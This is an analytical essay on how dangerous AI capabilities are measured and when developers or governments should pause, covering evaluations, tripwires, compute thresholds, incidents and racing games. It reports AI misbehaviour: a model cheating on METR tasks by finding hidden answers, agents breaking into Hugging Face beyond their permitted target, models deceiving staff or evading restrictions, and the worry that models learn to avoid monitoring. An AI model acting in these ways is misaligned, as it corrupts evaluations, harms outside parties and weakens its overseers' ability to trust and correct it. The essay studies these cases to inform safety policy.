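Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol also made its time horizon difficult to measure in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In some tasks the model found hidden answers or exploited faults in the test instead of doing the work. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71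 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, or from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks, and so could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable evidence about a typical new model, but a judgement based on the trend is weakest when a model breaks from it, as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just done in AISI's cyber tests.

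METR responded by making harder tests. In November it published a new version of its chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, so the ceiling of May was not permanent. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, even with the new tasks.

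Some critics instead think these tests make AI look too capable. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI. In that data, the length of research tasks that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. METR accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that models do worse on messier work.

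Naam's evidence is a better reason to doubt that AI is about to take over research than to doubt the results of cyber tests. A company that wants AI to choose its next research project has no quick way to tell whether the choice was good. An attacker can usually see at once whether a password works or whether they have got into a server, and can try again if not.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

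In biology, a good test score may be weaker evidence that a model could cause real harm, because somebody has to do the physical work. AI models outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether that knowledge helps beginners in a laboratory.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading AI models, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

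The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter to AI multiplying them by more than two and a half.

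The interval is wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

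The participants' experience helps to explain why high test scores did not lead to more success. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. A government that relied on the written tests alone could have raised a false alarm about what beginners could do with these models.

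But the trial cannot show that later models are equally harmless. It began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and participants received GPT-5 only partway through. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since people may become better at using AI and developers may add tools that automate laboratory work. The participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process.

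The UK government gave a more worrying account when it presented AISI's first report on AI trends. It said AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before. The two findings may be compatible, because Hong and colleagues also saw signs that AI helped with individual steps. Neither finding shows how much a 2026 model would help a determined beginner with a whole project. A new trial could answer that better than another written test, but it would take months, and developers might replace the models before it ended.

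### How testers can narrow the gap

Defenders of testing reply that many of these failures have practical remedies, such as more thorough elicitation. In AISI's cyber tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks many times. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives a reliable answer, by checking when more computing stops helping models complete harder tasks. It is also looking for ways to use cheaper tests to predict the results of expensive ones.

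These improvements deal well with tests that stop too early. They help less when nobody has thought to test for a dangerous ability, or when an attacker finds a better technique after the model's release. This is one reason developers sometimes act when they "cannot rule out" a capability, without waiting for a test to prove it.

Outside testers help because the developer has a commercial interest in a good result. OpenAI gave METR the finished GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate, along with a version with fewer safeguards and access to the model's written reasoning. METR found the cheating and published it, and said it considered none of the time horizons reliable. A company assessing its own model might have preferred to report only the 11.3-hour figure that the usual rule produced.

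METR's independence had limits, though. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published report because it contained confidential information. METR says that it did not change any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. It advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A short test before release also gives evaluators too little access to answer some questions, such as whether a model is learning to avoid the company's monitoring. This is part of the case for placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

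Monitoring real use can reveal problems that no tester planned for. OpenAI monitored its own staff's use of AI, found cases in which models had tried to deceive people or get around restrictions, and shared them with METR. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour.

Developers can then turn what they learn into new tests. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

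The 0% may well reflect a real improvement. But METR had warned in June that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI would need other evidence to tell which explanation is right. Monitoring also begins only once people are using the model, and the new test was introduced only in response to the break-in.

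## Choosing the point at which to stop

A trigger for stopping has to be set in advance, but OpenAI wrote its test for models that stray beyond their permitted target only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Developers and governments mostly consider three kinds of trigger: the amount of computing used to train a model, the model's results in capability evaluations, and incidents in which a model has caused harm or nearly done so.

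| Trigger | When it can fire | How it misses danger | How it raises a false alarm | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | Better methods make a smaller model dangerous | A very large model turns out to be harmless | Anyone who can track chips and electricity |
| Tested capability | Once there is a working model | The test is too weak, or nobody has written one | The model does well in tests but adds little to real attacks | The developer, and any outside testers it lets in |
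| Incident | After something has gone wrong | The first incident is the catastrophe | The accident came from a faulty set-up | The victim and the developer, and others if either speaks up |

### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but it does not have to stop. It can also argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, by the campaign group PauseAI, proposes the same number as an actual limit on large general models, but admits that this limit may not be safe.

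Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, want a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both models fall below the European threshold but above theirs. They chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger point is, and because they think overshooting it would be far worse than stopping too soon.

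A compute threshold gives the earliest warning of the three, since a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it begins. Outsiders can also check it fairly well, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

The computing needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in about two years and 10^22 in a little over six. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7 on its own.

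Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, cites an estimate from the same research that the requirement halves every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If a leading developer paused, a rival with a tenth of its computing would catch up in a little over two years on the central estimate, or in about 17 months to nearly four years across the interval. A government setting a fixed schedule for lowering its threshold would have to choose a halving time from the 5-to-14-month range.

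Lowering the threshold every year also eventually causes problems. Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary home computers would one day be powerful enough to matter, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. They would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, a much more intrusive policy than counting chips.

Training compute also leaves out the capability a model gains later from tools and larger token budgets. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to test first, but it is a poor indicator of danger and gets worse each year that nobody revises it.

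### Tripwires

A trigger based on capability is closer to the harm. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes that developers commit to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, which he calls a tripwire, and to delaying the work if those protections are missing.

His six candidates are:

- advising a non-expert on how to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
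- helping a state with moderate resources to develop much more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion far cheaper for the same effect
- raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws
- automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it.

Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He left out dangers that a developer can easily remove, because it can do so at once. He also wanted each tripwire to be specific enough to test. Companies' early frameworks used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which people could interpret differently in good faith.

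For each tripwire, Karnofsky describes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within about a year. For biological weapons, it might test whether a model can guide an amateur through a complete laboratory task that is safe but about as difficult as making a weapon. Easier tests are useful while models fail them, because a model that fails an easy test would presumably fail the hard one. Once models pass the easy tests, developers can no longer use the results as evidence of safety, but they don't have clear evidence of danger either. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in practice, but no better test would be available, so Karnofsky thinks developers should assume that the danger may well be real.

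The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was almost a limit eval, but a company could not run a trial like it for every new model.

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He calls his list of tripwires a sketch and thought the case for very high damage was weaker for the two on cyber than for some of the others. OpenAI later gave a model its highest danger rating for the first time, and that rating was for cyber.

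A tripwire fires later than a compute threshold, because somebody has to build the model before anyone can test it. This delay is Scher and colleagues' main objection to tripwires. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another.

### When AI does the research

A tripwire for automated AI research is hard to define. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) set out two thresholds in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. A company crosses the first when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. At that point, they say, it should still thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and it should be able to detect agents that misuse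 its computers.

The second threshold comes when AI agents, with help from only a handful of people, can quickly give AI systems catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computation of a frontier training run. Catastrophic capabilities here are those that could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. By that point, developers should be telling their governments promptly about new catastrophic risks and should be able to stop spies, employees and the AI itself from taking the software.

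Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Most of the protections take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started on them the day it crossed a threshold would be more than two years late.

Anthropic's figures from September 2026 show how hard such a threshold is to apply. The company reported that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Yet it found no sustained doubling in the pace of that research.

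The two findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace this way. People also spend time supervising the AI, so the gain from a 26% share could easily be smaller.

A trigger set at AI doing a quarter of all research would have been met in August, but one set at a doubled pace of progress would not. Karnofsky's tripwire also considers both AI's share of the work and the pace of progress. It is met if AI can do all the tasks of a top company's research teams at similar cost, or if progress becomes dramatically faster than in 2022–2024. Anthropic's figures seem to fall short of both conditions. The first threshold of Clymer and colleagues depends on what the company would lose without its agents, which neither figure measures.

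The share of research is the earlier signal, but a company can raise it by giving AI easy work. The pace of research is more directly related to the danger, but it takes time to confirm that a change in pace is "sustained". In that time, a share that grew from under 1% to 26% in six months could grow much further. Outsiders can't check either figure without access to the company, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

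### Incidents

An incident can persuade people who would not be persuaded by any test score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents involved were not running on GPT-6 Astra, the first model to receive the company's highest cyber rating. The incident therefore exposed a danger that the ratings had not, partly because a rating describes what a model can do, and the surprise was which target the agents chose.

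It is hard to say how much effect the incident had by itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the new urgency to both the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be dangerous. The two came within weeks of each other.

Incidents can also be a misleading guide to when to stop. If an accident happens because someone left a network connection open, the remedy is to close the connection. OpenAI used its two weeks partly for repairs of this sort, such as better isolation and network controls, and partly to improve how it trains models to behave.

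Victims can sometimes notice an incident that the developer missed. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. But if a model damages only its developer's own systems, there is no outside victim to report it. A policy of waiting for an incident also works only if the first serious one is small enough that people can still learn from it.

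### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Since tests can miss a danger, a developer may decide to act before it has proof. OpenAI first did this prominently in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. In biology, the company rates a model High if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI said that it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, but that it would treat the product as High.

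The evidence was mixed. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests, and rated its success at their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They also found errors that could delay a somewhat experienced person by months. OpenAI explained that earlier models had been close to the threshold and that a series of small improvements could take a model past it. This worry is sensible, because a company that compared each model only with the one before might never see an improvement large enough to act on.

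Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without strong protections. These included refusing suspicious requests and sending some for expert review. OpenAI released the product, and it treated GPT-5 the same way the following month.

OpenAI followed a clearer rule in its decision on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In November 2025, it had rated an earlier coding model below High in cybersecurity but expected others to reach that level soon. In February, OpenAI announced in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) that GPT-5.3-Codex would be the first model it treated as High.

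OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a minimum score, which it called a canary threshold. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one test, which counted as evidence that they had not reached the High capability level, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.

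After the model passed the tests, the company no longer had a reason to say that the model was not High. Passing did not prove that it was High, though, because none of the tests had the active defenders or the clutter of a real network.

A small difference in test results could separate the two ratings. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. It scored 87% on OpenAI's test of consistency, and the new model scored 90%. With 34 tasks and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three attempts. The gap was wider in the simulated attacks, where the new model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one in 8.

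GPT-5.3-Codex's High rating may have been a false alarm. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that the model was strong at individual tasks but completed none of the full scenarios in one of Irregular's tests. The evaluation described the rating as a "conservative deployment posture".

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level of cyber capability above High. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

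By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. So OpenAI made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under the old security rules.

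Taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies to almost any model. The canary thresholds made the phrase usable because the company had said beforehand what would count as ruling out the danger. The thresholds will stop being useful once every new model exceeds them, and the company will need something like Karnofsky's limit evals.

The rule is also easier to follow when acting on it causes little disruption. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, a false alarm meant extra filters and some annoyed users. A developer that had to halt all training whenever it could not rule out a danger would have a strong incentive to conclude that it had ruled the danger out.

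OpenAI writes the levels, runs most of the tests and makes the decision, so outsiders must take much of this on trust. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of that product's safeguards, says that a claim to have met OpenAI's High standard for security would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

### What an alarm is worth

How much a test result should change a decision depends on how common dangerous models are. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose 1 model in 20 is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

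| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Clean result | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of 135 alarms, 40 are correct, or about 30%. Most alarms are false even though the test is fairly good, because harmless models are much more common than dangerous ones. A model that passes the test still has a 10 in 865 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.2%.

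Suppose also that a pause would prevent the harm completely. It is then worth its cost if

probability of danger × harm > cost of the pause

After an alarm, a pause is justified only if the harm is more than 3.4 times the cost of pausing (135 / 40), and after a clean result only if it is more than about 86 times the cost (865 / 10). If the harm were $100 billion, a pause would be worth up to about $30 billion after an alarm and a little over $1 billion after a clean result. Both sums would halve if a pause had only an even chance of preventing the harm.

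Acting when danger cannot be ruled out is like using a more sensitive test. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and the test catches 95% of them but also flags 40% of harmless ones. Only about 11% of flagged models are then dangerous, so pausing after a flag is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent is more than 9 times the loss from pausing. A model that passes the test has about a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. The more sensitive test is therefore useful for deciding when to add filters, but not when to shut down a laboratory.

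### Stopping now, later or not at all

Scher and colleagues would set limits now. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and in the example a harm of that size would be more than 86 times the cost of almost any pause. A clean test result would then not change the decision, so there is no reason to wait for one. They add that waiting makes a halt harder because chips spread and governments may build secret facilities. The halt might have to last decades, until researchers have a years-long record of making AI systems safe. They accept that a halt would mean giving up real benefits and would impose costs on industry.

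PauseAI reaches a similar conclusion from a rule it credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that people facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it will fall on the earliest possible date. The rule makes sense if acting too early does little harm. Applying it to every uncertain danger would stop a great deal of harmless work.

Carlsmith puts more weight on being able to stop, which he calls "building the brakes". Someone can support this while doubting that today's models justify a halt. In the example, information from a test changes the break-even point from 86 to 3.4, but that information is worth nothing to a government that could not act on an alarm. Monitoring and agreements take time to set up, like the protections that Clymer and colleagues describe. Carlsmith would have developers earn approval for each new stage instead of relying on one long pause. He thinks restraint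 could last a few years but doubts that it could last decades.

Karnofsky would wait for the tripwire and delay work only if the protections were not ready. He wants to reduce catastrophic risk without slowing technology unnecessarily. In the example, his approach makes most sense for harms between 3.4 and 86 times the loss from a pause, because in that range the test result determines whether to pause. The approach depends heavily on the quality of the test, and he leaves others to work out how to enforce the commitments.

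People who oppose stopping on present evidence may accept this arithmetic but dispute the numbers used in it. If 1 model in 1,000 is dangerous instead of 1 in 20, an alarm is right less than 1% of the time, and stopping after an alarm is justified only if the harm would be at least about 126 times the cost of stopping. Some think loss of control over AI is too speculative to count at all. Others expect a pause to fail because somebody else would build the model anyway.

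Carlsmith thinks many opponents of slowing AI development avoid the hardest case, in which humanity might survive only by slowing down. If they admit this possibility, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". This is a strong reply to someone who rules out restraint altogether, but a weaker one to someone who would stop on better evidence. That person has good reason to help develop the means to stop.

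### The price of being early

The most obvious drawback of a pause is that it delays whatever good the technology would do. Carlsmith describes 2026 work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that considers only the interests of people alive today. If a safe superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, each year of delay means more people die before they can benefit. On this view, a pause is worthwhile only while it reduces the risk from AI faster than people are dying of other causes. Bostrom finds that this usually justifies a pause of a few years at most, even if the initial risk is very high, because the ideal length depends on how quickly the risk falls.

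About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, he roughly estimates that a pause is worthwhile as long as each year of it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks a reduction of that size would be easy at first, when researchers could make the simplest improvements, and harder later. Bostrom assumes a yearly death rate of 2.5%, which Carlsmith considers too high.

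Both calculations count against PauseAI's demand for proof of safety before work resumes. If the risk has fallen to 1% and more research would hardly lower it, further delay may do more harm than good. But the calculations assume that superintelligence would bring enormous benefits soon after it arrived. Delaying an ordinary new model by a few months would do much less harm.

A false alarm also makes the next alarm less persuasive. In the example, there is about a 35% chance that the first three alarms are all false. A government that had ordered three expensive and unnecessary pauses might well ignore the fourth alarm. Carlsmith similarly worries that badly judged restraint could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

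A second test would help. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, 77% of the models that failed both would be dangerous. A developer could tighten security when a model fails the first test and stop work only if it also fails the second. But the second test would wrongly clear 8 of the 40 dangerous models, so the tighter security should stay in place even for models that pass it. Real tests also tend to share weaknesses, which would make the second one less informative.

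The third drawback is that progress may build up during a pause and arrive all at once when it ends. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause and is quoted by PauseAI, calls this problem a hardware overhang. If the amount of computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, developers could buy 16 times as much with the same money after a ten-year pause, and could suddenly train much more powerful models.

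Over a short pause, better algorithms would matter more than better chips. In two years, chips would improve about 1.7-fold at Belrose's rate, while algorithms would improve ninefold at the rate Scher and colleagues use. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly in a pause, because fewer people would work on them, with less computing power for experiments. PauseAI proposes pausing hardware research too, and keeping the limits until developers know how to build safe models. That would make the pause broader and harder to enforce.

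Developers could also resume in steps, training a slightly larger model each time and testing it before going on to the next. The progress that had built up during the pause would then arrive gradually, but the delay would be longer. Each company would have to leave idle some chips it could be using, and it would be tempted to skip a step if it thought a rival was about to.

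## Whether rivals have reason to stop

Several groups of researchers have modelled mathematically whether rival developers or states will stop once they recognise a danger, and have reached different answers. In some models, two self-interested rivals race until disaster strikes, while in others they slow down without a signed agreement. The answers differ mostly because the researchers make different assumptions about what the rivals believe and whether one side's restraint makes anyone safer.

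### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance that its AI causes a disaster.

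A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
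|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity make a disaster more likely, and so, more surprisingly, does a team's knowledge of its own skill. A team that doesn't know its skill has an even chance of beating a single rival, so it has a lot to lose by making its AI less safe. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, because it will seldom win anyway. It can win only if its rival is also weak, and then a small cut in safety may decide the race.

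When the teams know each other's skill, the danger depends on how close the race is. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and the enmity is 1, so the other team gains nothing from the leader's success. That team would give up nearly all its safety to win, so the leader can stay ahead only by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

The teams in this model choose once, cannot react to each other, and have no option to stop. The model therefore shows how rivalry reduces safety in a race that is sure to finish, but not whether the rivals would prefer to stop.

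### How beliefs about danger change the game

Carlsmith considers two countries that could call off their race. Country A believes the risk of human extinction is 50% if A rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if country B does, and 10% if neither rushes. Carlsmith doesn't put values on the outcomes, but his case can be analysed as a game by adding illustrative values. Suppose A values a world order of its own making at 1, one of B's making at 0.4, a mixed order at 0.7 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to be first.

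Rushing alone is then worth 0.50 to A (50% of 1), and mutual restraint is worth 0.63 (90% of 0.7). The last column shows what happens if A thinks the risk is only 20% when it rushes and 25% when B rushes.

| | Value to A if the risks are 50% and 60% | Value to A if they are 20% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Only A rushes | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Both rush | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Only B rushes | 0.16 | 0.30 |

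At the higher risks, this is a stag hunt, because A does better by making the same choice as B. Holding back is then the better choice if A is at least 57% sure that B will hold back too. At the lower risks, it is a prisoner's dilemma, because A does better by rushing whether or not B holds back.

Only A's belief about the danger has changed. With these values, A has no reason to rush alone once it thinks the risk of doing so is above 37%, because rushing alone is then worth less than 0.63.

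B has its own table and may have different beliefs. If B puts the risk of its own rush at 20%, it will rush whatever A does. A will expect this and rush too, although it thinks the risk is 50%. One government's optimism can therefore lead to a race that the other wants to avoid.

Carlsmith adds that if the danger is great enough, both countries may hold back regardless of what each expects the other to do. Suppose both countries finish their AIs in a mutual rush, and either AI could cause extinction independently of the other. Humanity then has a 20% chance of surviving (50% × 40%), and a mutual rush is worth 0.14 to A. That is slightly less than the 0.16 A gets if B rushes alone, so A would hold back even if it were sure B would rush.

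In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to punish a country for rushing, but in a stag hunt it may be enough to reassure each country that the other is holding back. Diplomats therefore need to know which game they are in. Carlsmith worries that people who assume a prisoner's dilemma will help cause a race. If country A announces that B is bound to cheat and that A will therefore rush, B has less reason to hold back.

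Some company leaders describe their position in terms that fit a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers are weak evidence, since a company that planned to keep racing would also want its rivals to believe it was willing to stop.

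### When firms can change speed

Real developers can speed up, slow down and respond to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that can do this at any moment. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety level, representing progress in safety research and in society's preparations, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1.

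A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the safety level. It can then strike at any time, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters strike, can grow as that firm gets further above the safety level. The hazard continues during a pause until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows by a proportion α for each unit of capability it adds and shrinks by a proportion β for each unit its rival adds. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. They compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, the firms try to keep their capability level with safety, and a leader waits for its rival to catch up if the wait is worthwhile.

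Suppose the hazard is the same at every distance above safety. If it rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make a race equally valuable. Which pattern is stable then depends on two cutoffs:

| Hazard | Stable pattern |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

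The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, the firms prefer racing together to pacing together. Neither wants a slowdown, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. The public may want one badly, but the model includes only the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the wider harm.

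Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but each would still race against a rival certain to race. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α and gets nothing in return. This is a stag hunt played over time. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The leader would have been better off slowing down if its rival had responded by pacing.

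Above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. The leader alone determines the risk until the rival catches up, so it protects itself by spending a short time at the safety level.

Suppose, for illustration, that safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and that each year of racing adds 20% to a firm's own profit and takes 10% off its rival's. The cutoffs are then hazards of 5% and 10% a year. If safety research sped up to three-quarters of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5% and 5%, because pacing would cost the firms less profit. A hazard of 6%, which previously allowed both racing and pacing, would then rule out racing.

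But if the firms are already far above the safety level, they may not be willing to wait for safety to catch up. Suppose the hazard is 7.5% and both firms discount future profits at 30% a year. Two equally advanced firms would pause if safety could catch up within about 10 months. If it needed longer, they would keep racing, because pausing would sacrifice too much growth and still leave them exposed to the risk in the meantime. This argument for intervening early relies only on the firms' own interests.

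The firms in this model know where the safety level is and how fast the risk rises above it, which no real developer does. Safety also advances at the same rate in the model whatever the firms do. In practice, developers pay for much of the safety research, and more capable AI systems may help with it.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing between the cutoffs depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it releases it, during which its rival can't see the capability.

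Suppose both firms have promised to pace their development, and one secretly starts racing. If the rival notices only after six months, it will have kept pacing all that time. It can then race too, but both firms have the same top speed, so the cheat keeps its lead. The threat of a race in response deters cheating only if that lead is small, so a long delay in detection brings back the temptation to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

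With the same invented growth and discount rates, the longest lag at which pacing can survive is:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

The lengths of these lags depend on how fast the industry is growing. If all the yearly rates were five times higher, the lags would be a fifth as long, and the hazard would have to reach 25% a year before pacing could work at all. The 10.5 months would shrink to about two. OpenAI's six months of internal use of GPT-4 would then have been much too long, while Anthropic's six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview would barely have been short enough.

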